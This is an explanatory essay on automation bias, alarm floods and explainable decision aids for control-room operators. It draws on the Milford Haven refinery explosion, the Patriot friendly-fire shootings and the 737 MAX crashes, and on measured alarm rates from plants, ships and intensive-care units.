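# Automation bias, alarm floods and explainable AI in operator decision support

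## Basic ideas about alarms, decision aids and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Early research dealt mostly with aircraft cockpits, but the bias can do harm wherever a few people supervise a large, dangerous and mostly automatic system, such as a refinery or a power station. An older problem in control rooms is that when equipment fails, alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them. Software can sort the alarms and suggest a cause, but an overloaded operator is badly placed to check whether the software is right. Explainable AI, which gives users reasons for its outputs, is one proposed solution.

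### From a measurement to an alarm

One or two people in a central control room often run an entire process plant, according to *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability. They may sit for up to 12 hours in front of a distributed control system, the computer network that reads the plant's instruments and drives its valves and pumps. Automatic controllers make most of the minute-to-minute adjustments. When something goes wrong, the operators must notice it, work out the cause and location, choose a response and carry it out. The international standard for alarm systems, IEC 62682 (*Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, 2022), models this work as detecting, diagnosing and responding.

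Noticing cannot depend on people watching the screens. A complex plant has thousands of variables to monitor, as *Pre-Warning for the Remaining Time to Alarm* points out, and attention fails even on a single dial. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on earlier vigilance studies to put the limit at about half an hour for a display on which very little happens. So the control system does the watching. Engineers give a variable a high limit, a low limit or both, and the system compares each new reading with them. Li and Cheng (2023), in *A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis*, write the rule like this:

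$$a(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x(t) \ge x_{HA} \text{ or } x(t) \le x_{LA} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x(t)$ is the reading at time $t$, $x_{HA}$ and $x_{LA}$ are the high and low limits, and the alarm is on when $a(t)$ equals 1. A reading that hovers around a limit will switch the alarm on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. They can suppress it with a delay timer or with a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the reading has moved back inside the limit by a set amount. Such settings reduce false alarms but make missed or late alarms more likely.

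A new alarm flashes and sounds until the operator acknowledges it. Acknowledging it stops the noise but changes nothing in the plant. In *OperAItor* (2026), which describes language-model agents for running a chemical process and a benchmark with 22 configured alarms, a worsening condition triggers first the alarm, then an interlock (an automatic protective action), and finally a plant stop. Because an alarm does not itself determine what to do, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wants every alarm to have a defined response and to come early enough for the operator to complete it. In alarm rationalisation, a team enforces such a rule by reviewing every configured alarm and removing, merging or re-ranking those that need no distinct action from the operator.

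### One fault, many alarms

The limit rule checks each variable separately, but the equipment shares pipes, heat and power, so one fault can raise several alarms. Li and Cheng give the example of an overheating boiler. The high temperature raises the first alarm. More water then evaporates, which raises a low-water alarm, and then the steam pressure moves out of range and raises a third. A stopped pump can likewise set off low-flow alarms downstream. Process Online's *Alarming discoveries* lists this among the usual sources of alarm floods.

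Automatic controllers compensate for disturbances, so they can hide a growing failure until it is beyond their control, as Bainbridge warned. By the time the alarms come, the controllers may have no adjustment left to make. Alarms can also far outnumber their causes. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites analyses of a three-day alarm flood in which two main alarms would have been enough.

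An alarm flood is a period in which alarms reach one operator faster than that person can handle them, usually ten or more in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which takes its definitions from the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191, says a flood starts at, for example, "more than ten" alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The consultancy exida puts the start at ten or more. This one-alarm difference hardly matters to an operator, but it can lead two analysts to count different numbers of floods in the same log. IEC adapted the first edition of its own standard, IEC 62682, from ISA-18.2 and brought later American changes into the second.

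The threshold for ending a flood is lower than the threshold for starting one, so that a lull in the middle of an upset does not split one flood into several. For example, if successive ten-minute alarm counts are 3, 14, 8, 6 and 4, the flood begins in the second interval, continues through the third and fourth although neither count reaches ten, and ends in the fifth.

The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need roughly ten minutes to handle a single alarm, from assessing the situation to seeing the reading start returning to normal. In an alarm flood, the operator has a minute or less for each one. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, people can perhaps respond to ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, provided the alarms are simple. Beyond that, they miss alarms, or give up on the alarm list and look for the cause some other way. Their situation awareness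 suffers, which means they are less able to tell what state the plant is in, what that state means and where it is heading. HSE reports that staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion there.

### What a decision aid adds

A decision aid is software that diagnoses a problem or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a human. Bainbridge used a list from a 1981 study of airline crews to distinguish advice about the relative importance of problems, their underlying causes, the actions available and how to carry one out. An aid that goes further down this list leaves the operator with less of the original work.

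Ranking alarms looks like the most modest kind of decision aid, because the operator still has to diagnose the fault and choose a response, but it can still hide a fault. Li and Cheng's method, for example, searches old alarm logs for the "first-out" alarm, the one that starts a familiar series, so that operators can ignore the rest. The software finds sets of alarms that often occur together, then calculates how often alarm $Y$ appears in the sequences that contain alarm $X$, a ratio called the confidence of the rule. If a boiler's temperature alarm appears in 40 recorded sequences and the low-water alarm in 36 of those, the confidence is 36/40, or 0.9. Further checks on conditional probabilities and on the order of the alarms determine which one comes first. If the boiler later overheats and also springs a leak, the two alarms could look just like the familiar pair, and a display that hides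 the low-water alarm as redundant would also hide the leak.

An aid that names a cause takes over more of the diagnosis. The operator still has to judge whether that cause fits the readings and decide what to do about it. If the aid recommends an action, the operator only chooses whether to accept it. Refusing well is harder than it sounds, because the operator has to reconstruct the diagnosis behind the recommendation before finding fault with it. Bainbridge saw little point in going further and having the computer issue instructions that a person merely carries out, since the computer could just as well operate a more reliable device.

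### Bias, trust and reliance

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the decision aid did not report it. For example, the operator may miss a leak even though another screen shows the water level falling. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, the aid may attribute a high temperature reading to a faulty sensor, and the operator may keep the boiler running even though the steam pressure shows that the heat is real. Both definitions require that other evidence was available, because if no instrument could have exposed the mistake, the operator was unlucky and more care would not have helped.

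Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring automation too little, usually because it has worked well so far. Researchers long treated it separately from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, proposes that attention explains both. It reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Operators face the same competition during an alarm flood.

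Trust is an attitude towards an aid, and reliance is what a person does with it. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a record of decisions. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but other factors also affect reliance. For example, an operator with no time to check an aid's advice may follow it without trusting it much. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named mental workload and risk alongside trust as influences on whether operators use automation, and added that large individual differences make its use hard to predict.

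Over-reliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both depend on whether the output is correct, so how often people agree with an aid does not measure either one. If an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, an operator who accepts every output over-relies ten times, while one who rejects 20 outputs, including all ten wrong ones, under-relies ten times. A display change that only makes operators more likely to agree with the aid would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

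Under-reliance also occurs in practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge also quoted a 1972 observation that operators let a computer assign most tasks when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. This seems to conflict with the finding that complacency is associated with multiple tasks. Overload may increase or decrease reliance, depending on the work and on what people think the computer can do.

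The usual goal is calibrated trust, which means that operators trust an aid as much as its reliability in the current case warrants. A good average record is a poor guide to that reliability. An aid may diagnose common pump failures almost perfectly but be useless on a fault that never appeared in its data, and operators most need to know how reliable the aid is when the fault is unfamiliar.

### Bainbridge's ironies

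Operators would calibrate their trust more easily if they kept the skills to do the job themselves, but Bainbridge argues that automation wears those skills away. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", including the rare, hard cases. Operators also lose the routine work that used to give them practice.

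Operators who only monitor an automated process can lose both skill and knowledge. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator can end up controlling the process like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and learn which strategies work by trying them and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. On manual plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system gets no such preparation, and has to act on minimal information just when controlling the plant takes more skill than usual.

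If a company automates decisions because the computer makes them faster and takes more factors into account, operators cannot check them one by one in real time. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear what standard they should use. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer under these conditions an "impossible" task.

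*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on existing studies rather than a new experiment. Some of its claims were openly tentative, such as the worry that early automated plants were still relying on the skills of former manual operators. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends its logic to engineers who try to reduce human variability through training, procedures and automation, and argues that few of those measures would work without people's ability to adapt.

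### Explanations and operator authority

Bainbridge also made an early case for explainable advice. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace the reasoning back to the point of disagreement. But Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

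In this field, an explanation is information on why a decision aid produced a particular output. One common form is feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to the output. For example, a diagnosis of boiler overheating might rest mostly on the temperature reading and partly on the water level. An attribution can describe the model's calculation accurately and still mislead about the boiler if the model has learned the wrong pattern.

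Transparency, a broader term than explainable AI, means displaying what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, whether or not AI is involved. A screen that shows a valve almost fully open, and predicts when the controller will be unable to open it further, is transparent in this sense even if it offers no diagnosis. Cognitive forcing is a step in the interface that makes operators think before they see or accept advice, for instance by asking for their own diagnosis first.

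All of these are meant to support operator authority, which is the right to decide together with the information, time and controls needed to use it. An operator with a "reject" button but only twenty seconds and no view of the underlying readings has the right to decide but too little time and information to use it well. Explanations can add information, but they take time to read, and operators have little time during an alarm flood. Do explanations help overloaded operators use their authority well?

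## What accident investigations found

None of the operators in the best-known accidents in this field had an AI explanation, so any claim about what one would have changed is inference. Three sets of official investigations are the most useful for showing how people failed without one. At the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, operators had far too many alarms and no decision aid. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had a decision aid and followed it when it was wrong. In 2018 and 2019, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft faced several alerts at once while an automatic function they knew little about pushed the nose down.

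### Milford Haven, 1994

According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a thunderstorm on the morning of Sunday 24 July upset several units, and a lightning strike started a fire that forced the crude distillation unit to shut down. During the morning, staff shut down every unit of the neighbouring Pembroke Cracking Company plant except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. HSE concluded that they should have shut it down too.

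In the cracking unit, pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbon into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. When the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. The flow exceeded the capacity of the drum meant to catch liquid before the flare, and the drum's outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and ignited some 110 metres away. The explosion happened about five hours after the plant upset began.

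According to HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, the operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, one every two to three seconds. That is about 257 in ten minutes, or more than 25 times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. At that rate, an operator can only silence each alarm and go on to the next.

Sorting by priority would have helped very little. The plant had about 2,040 configured alarms, and its engineers had ranked 87% of them as high priority. If the alarms that sounded that day had the same mix as the configured ones, an operator who ignored everything below high priority would have got rid of only about one in eight. (The industry adopted targets for alarm rates and priorities later.)

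One of the alarms, at 12.56, concerned the flare drum itself. It came about 25 minutes before the explosion, and as far as HSE could establish, nobody saw it. By the IChemE Safety Centre's rule of thumb of ten minutes per alarm, an operator who noticed it and knew what it meant would have had enough time to respond. Operators missed the alarm among the others, but because the system did report the problem, this was not an omission error in the sense used for decision aids.

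This is inference, but making the flare-drum alarm stand out would probably have done more to save the plant than explaining it, since its meaning was already fairly clear. Better alarm priorities or a separate panel for the few alarms that warn of a major release might have been enough, and neither requires AI.

The shut valve is a better case for an explanation. HSE criticised the control-room graphics for giving operators no overview of the process. The useful comparison would have been a simple balance of liquid in and liquid out:

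$$\frac{dV}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

Here $V$ is the volume of liquid in the vessel, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. If the volume keeps rising about as fast as liquid enters, almost nothing is leaving, whatever the valve indicator shows. A decision aid that displayed the inflow and the rate of volume rise next to the word "open" would have given the operators a reason to doubt the indicator. If the aid had relied on the indicated valve position instead, it could have explained its reasoning perfectly and still led them to look for the problem in the wrong place.

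The state of the instruments makes the second possibility a serious one. Of 39 instrument loops that investigators tested, 24 were deficient. (A loop is the chain from a sensor through the controller to a valve or display.) Suppose an aid had based a diagnosis on three of those 39 loops, picked at random. The chance that all three were sound is

$$\frac{15}{39}\times\frac{14}{38}\times\frac{13}{37} \approx 0.05,$$

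or about one in twenty. The real odds may have been better, since a deficient loop does not always give a false reading and the tested loops may not have been typical of the plant. Even so, a decision aid at Milford Haven would have had to diagnose its own instruments before it could diagnose the process.

HSE recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rest on an operator's response to an alarm. If overfilling a vessel can cause an explosion, the plant needs a safeguard that does not depend on a person's attention, such as an automatic trip that cuts the feed or a flare system big enough to take the liquid. By the same reasoning, a plant that is unsafe when an operator misses an alarm is also unsafe when the operator misses or misreads an explanation of that alarm.

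### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot crews had the opposite problem, because their computer gave them one clear answer that was wrong. Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its computers track and classify objects in the air, and the crew sees what MIT Technology Review describes as "the computers' conclusions" as icons on a screen.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into how a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003. The Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when the battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. Its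 crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

Later in the same war, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the war. Nine (82%) were against real ballistic missiles, and the other two were against the F/A-18 and the Tornado. The Tornado was the only target engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so no engagement in that category was against a hostile target.

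Two of the system's 11 targets were friendly, which can happen even when the error rate is very low. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared nine engagements of enemy missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights, and called it a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friends to enemies. The two mistaken shootings amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but they were a large share of the targets because there were so few enemy missiles.

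The same arithmetic shows how little the missing IFF reply should have counted. If, for illustration, one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to reply and missiles never reply, silence makes a missile 20 times more likely relative to a friend, moving the odds from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 200. The rest of the evidence would have to come from the object's flight path. But a Tornado descending towards its own airfield fitted the flight-path criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The RAF inquiry found that these criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq was known to have.

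Hawley, who studied the shootings for the Army Research Laboratory, considered this a case of automation bias, which he took to mean unwarranted over-reliance on automation. But a commission error requires available contrary evidence, and the Patriot crew had little. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The codes for one of the two relevant IFF modes had not been loaded. The other mode worked on the battery's side, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew's best chance of getting contrary evidence was to wait. The inquiry thought that if they had, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but waiting would have looked reckless to people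 who believed a missile was coming at them.

According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted a similar loss of skill 20 years earlier.

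Hawley traces the problem further back, to designers who automated functions without working out what was left for the crew to do. Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Hawley therefore warns against putting too much blame on operators who "had been trained to do" what they did. This account calls for some caution, because the general who commissioned the study had already complained of "absolute trust in automation", so the investigators started with the diagnosis they later confirmed.

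An explanation could have made things worse. If the screen had listed the reasons for the classification, the crew would have read that the object was descending towards them, matched a missile's profile and had not answered the IFF query. These reasons were all true, and they all favoured firing. A more useful explanation would have shown how weak they were: one set of codes was missing, friendly aircraft often failed to answer, and the profile also fitted an aircraft coming in to land. I doubt anyone could have absorbed this in a minute. I infer from the record that it belonged in training, months before the war, when crews had time to learn which classifications to distrust.

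### The 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX pilots tried to counteract an automated system rather than deferring to it, and had to work out what it was doing while other warnings competed for their attention. Boeing had added the system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how it worked. MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. It then moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted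 again five seconds later.

MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time. On both accident flights the left sensor was wrong, and the error affected more than MCAS. It set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. It also made the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which raised further alerts. One fault produced several symptoms, much as in the overheating boiler, but here one of the symptoms was MCAS pushing the aircraft's nose down.

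The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew landed it safely. The NTSB's account, based on the preliminary investigations, allows a comparison of the three flights.

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | Crew's response to the nose-down inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° higher | Countered several, then cut off electric trim and trimmed by hand | Landed |
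| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° higher | Countered more than 20, the last few only partly | 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° higher | Countered two, the first only partly, then apparently cut off electric trim and later restored it | 157 deaths |

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting off the electric trim. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause this movement, so the test pilots did not face a stick shaker or disagreeing instruments. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions and the crews' real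 experience, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

Boeing seems to have chosen to hide MCAS from pilots. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, distinguish automation whose workings people can see from automation that people see through, as if it were not there. They cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that Boeing intended MCAS to be the second kind. This approach can work well until the automation fails and the operator has to diagnose a system that the designers deliberately hid.

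Partway through the Lion Air flight, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This would have kept MCAS inactive, because it worked only with the flaps retracted. When the crew retracted the flaps, the nose-down inputs resumed. A crew who knew the rule might have left the flaps extended. A short message such as "automatic nose-down trim active: left sensor high, right sensor normal" might also have connected the symptoms and pointed to the cause. Both suggestions are inferences, and the second depends on comparing the two sensors. An explanation based only on the data MCAS used would have wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

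The Ethiopian pilots had more information because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued an emergency directive after the Lion Air crash. It described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. The data suggest that the electric trim was back on about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing the procedure was not enough because the crew had to carry it out late and against heavy control forces. An explanation in the cockpit could have saved some seconds, but it could not have made the column easier to pull or undone the earlier trim movement.

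An explanation might have done more good after the previous Lion Air flight, when the aircraft was on the ground and nobody had to decide in seconds. The captain had reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer. A system that named the left sensor as the common cause of these symptoms could have given the maintenance staff a better lead.

The NTSB asked the FAA to develop standards for cockpit diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and rank them, and then to require such tools on large passenger aircraft. It cited the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, whose crew also received a series of failure messages that did not lead them to the cause. The recommendation rests on accidents and on research into how people cope with competing alerts, not on a test of a diagnostic tool. The NTSB did not show that such a tool would have saved either aircraft.

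### Less reliance on operators, or more?

The investigators drew seemingly opposite lessons. HSE did not want a refinery's safety to depend on an operator's response. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control, because the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

Much of the difference lies in the consequences of a wrong automatic action. If a trip stops the feed to a vessel that is not full, the company loses production and has to restart the unit, which carries some risk. If a Patriot battery fires at an aircraft misidentified as a missile, people die. A refinery usually has a state that is safer than carrying on, and an automatic system can put it in that state without correctly identifying the cause of the problem. A missile battery under apparent attack and an aircraft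 just after take-off have no safe state that is as easy to reach.

MCAS shows the danger of applying HSE's recommendation carelessly. It also acted without waiting for a person, but it relied on one sensor, and its action was dangerous when that sensor was wrong. Milford Haven's faulty instruments could likewise have defeated an automatic trip by failing to show that the vessel was full. Replacing the operator with an automatic system as the last line of defence helps only if that system has its own reliable measurements and fails safely.

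Giving operators more control also helps only under certain conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the right to hold fire, but they lacked time, a view of the airspace, and training in when to doubt the computer. The Defense Science Board therefore called for changes to software, displays and training, none of which a confirmation button would have provided. Hawley quotes its advice to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

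### What a case can establish

Accident reports are good evidence that something can happen, and a few well-recorded cases are enough to refute an assumption that it won't. Boeing assumed that trained pilots would promptly recognise unwanted stabilizer movement as a runaway stabilizer, but three crews in succession did not respond as expected. At Milford Haven, operators missed a vital alarm even though they had 25 minutes to respond to it.

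Accident investigations cannot establish how often such failures happen, because investigators study the flights and shifts that went wrong. Nobody counted the refineries where operators found the right alarm in a flood and shut the unit down. The Patriot record is unusual in having a count of friendly flights, but it still lacks the data to calculate a rate of over-reliance. That would require the number of wrong classifications that crews saw, including those they rejected, and the published reports give only the two that ended in a shooting. The previous Lion Air flight is valuable because near misses like it usually go unstudied, but a single comparison between two crews cannot show which of their many differences mattered.

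The causes of an accident are harder to establish than its events. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for the crash in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) groups them into design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. World of Aviation reproduces the definition of a contributing factor as something whose removal would have made a difference. Each of the nine is therefore a judgement about what would have happened without it, and the method does not measure how much each one contributed.

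Official investigators can also disagree. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed the second crash to repeated MCAS inputs caused by a false sensor reading. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), American and French investigators accepted Boeing's role but thought pilot error was also critical. The NTSB (2023) complained that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to human performance. Official accounts of the Tornado case differ less sharply. US Central Command stressed the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), while the British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.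 The choice of account affects whether the designer of a decision aid focuses on improving the transponder or on making the crew less trusting.

Hindsight affects all of these accounts. An investigator at Milford Haven knows that the flare-drum alarm mattered most and can find it in the log in seconds, but the operators had to pick it out without knowing that there would be an explosion. Hindsight also makes it easy to design an explanation, because the designer already knows which valve, sensor or aircraft to mention. A real decision aid would have to select from everything that might be wrong, and would sometimes select badly. Hawley reports that the general behind the Patriot study wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where the shootings were "almost inevitable". The crews cannot have seen them as inevitable before the war, when two of the tens of thousands of friendly flights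 to come would be shot down.

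## What alarm records from working plants show

Control systems log alarms on every shift, including the many shifts that never lead to an investigation, so their records can show whether alarm overload is rare or routine. It is routine on many plants and ships. The records are much less useful for determining which alarms were true or how operators interpreted them.

### Reading an alarm log

A log entry typically gives an alarm's name, its priority, and the time when it came on, the operator acknowledged it, or the reading returned to normal. Analysts usually start by counting the new alarms that reach one operator in each ten-minute period. A day has 144 such periods, so 144 alarms a day is an average of one per period.

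That average can mislead badly. If the 144 alarms arrive evenly, the operator's workload is light. If they all arrive during one 20-minute upset, the operator gets 72 every ten minutes, but the daily average is still one per ten minutes. Analysts therefore also calculate the share of time spent in flood. Human Reliability warns that companies often work only on the average, even when floods or standing alarms are the bigger problem.

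A standing alarm stays on because its condition persists, often long after the operator has acknowledged it. Engineers call it stale after 24 hours. Standing alarms clutter the alarm list and the plant diagrams, which makes new alarms harder to spot. Analysts also look for chattering alarms and rank all alarms by how often they occur. The few most frequent alarms, which engineers call "bad actors", can account for a large share of the total.

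The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) summarises the targets in EEMUA 191. ISA-18.2 recommends similar indicators, which a Solvay chemical plant used as its baseline, according to ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives typical targets for such indicators in *Alarm management by numbers*, along with the limits beyond which a plant should act.

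| Measure | EEMUA 191 target | Typical target (Emerson) | Action limit (Emerson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | Under 1 | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Under 10 after an upset | 10 | Over 10 |
| Share of time in flood | – | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Standing alarms | Under 10 on average | Under 5 stale on any day | Over 5 stale |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | – | About 1–5% | Over 20% |
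| Low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15%, 5% | 80%, 15%, 5% | High over 15% |

EEMUA 191 treats an average of one alarm every five minutes as manageable and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. After an upset, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes are hard to cope with. With more than 100, the operator will probably abandon the alarm system.

The upset target has some experimental support. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe an earlier study that used video of operators handling upsets in a training simulator to estimate the work per alarm at about 49 seconds. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, each alarm needs 49/0.8, or about 61 seconds, which allows roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre's much longer allowance of ten minutes per alarm includes waiting for the plant to respond.

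### Measured rates

EEMUA 191 grew out of a survey for HSE, whose results Bransby and Jenkinson presented to engineers in *Alarming performance* (1998). The survey covered 15 chemical and power plants and 96 control-room operators, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Later writers give different average alarm rates for it. Reising and Montgomery report about five alarms in ten minutes, while Atkinson's *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (2015) gives an industry average of two to four. Both figures are at least double the target that EEMUA 191 then set.

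Reising and Montgomery collected logs from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77, and about a third met the target of less than one. Only two came close to meeting the target for upsets, and those two may not have had a major upset. Twenty-four consoles had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. The averages include upsets, so the load in steady operation was lower. But the companies tended to submit data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

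Some recent figures are far higher. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues describe a Kuwaiti refinery expansion that added 200,000 alarm points. Before rationalisation, operators in one part of the plant each received an average of more than 450 alarms an hour, or 75 every ten minutes, so even the average rate counted as an alarm flood.

In *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing* (Chemical Processing, 2026), human-factors consultant David Strobhar describes an upset on a large crude-oil unit. It began when the operator switched on the advanced process control. There were 230 alarms in the next five minutes and 340 in the worst five minutes, half an hour into the upset. The peak rate was more than twice the rate before the Milford Haven explosion. The upset destroyed the catalyst in a downstream unit but caused no major accident.

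Ships have the same problem. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, analysed more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 vessels for *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026). MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half the vessels stayed under the benchmark of 30 alarms an hour, which is five times the EEMUA target for steady operation. Some cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, or about 18 every ten minutes. The highest peak was 4,691 in ten minutes, nearly eight a second. On ships that leave their engine rooms unattended, alarms disrupted 63% of the crew's rest periods.

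In 2024 Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, asked for alarm data from 42 drilling cabins, the control rooms from which drillers run the machinery on a rig. Embergsrud (2026) reports in *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin* that only about 24% could supply any. Some companies had installed analysis software and never used it. Most cabins with data met their own limits for new alarms but exceeded those for standing alarms, even though some companies set generous limits of 10 medium-priority and 80 low-priority standing alarms, where EEMUA 191 allows 10 in total.

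Even for the cabins with data, the alarm counts were incomplete. Drillers also listen to separate alarm systems for equipment such as the blowout preventer, which seals the well in an emergency, and no company had tools to analyse those. Embergsrud adds that the standard targets come from onshore process plants and may not suit people who are also driving machines. None of the companies reported looking into which targets would suit drillers.

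### How many alarms are false

A plant log records that a reading crossed its limit, but usually not whether the reading was accurate. Checking the reading requires a second, independent measurement taken at the same moment. Intensive-care monitors often provide one because they measure the patient's heart activity in several ways at once.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm and waveform from 461 patients in five intensive-care units over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 187 per bed per day were audible. Four nurse scientists judged all 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of dangerous heart rhythms. For example, they marked an alarm for a stopped heart as false if the blood-pressure trace was still pulsing. Two of them separately rated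 a sample of 300 alarms and agreed on 95% of them.

Of the alarms checked, 88.8% were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal quivering of the heart, to 97% for a type of slow heart rhythm. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the electrical traces, produced 45% of the alarms checked. This patient can't have raised the overall share by much, because even if all of their alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

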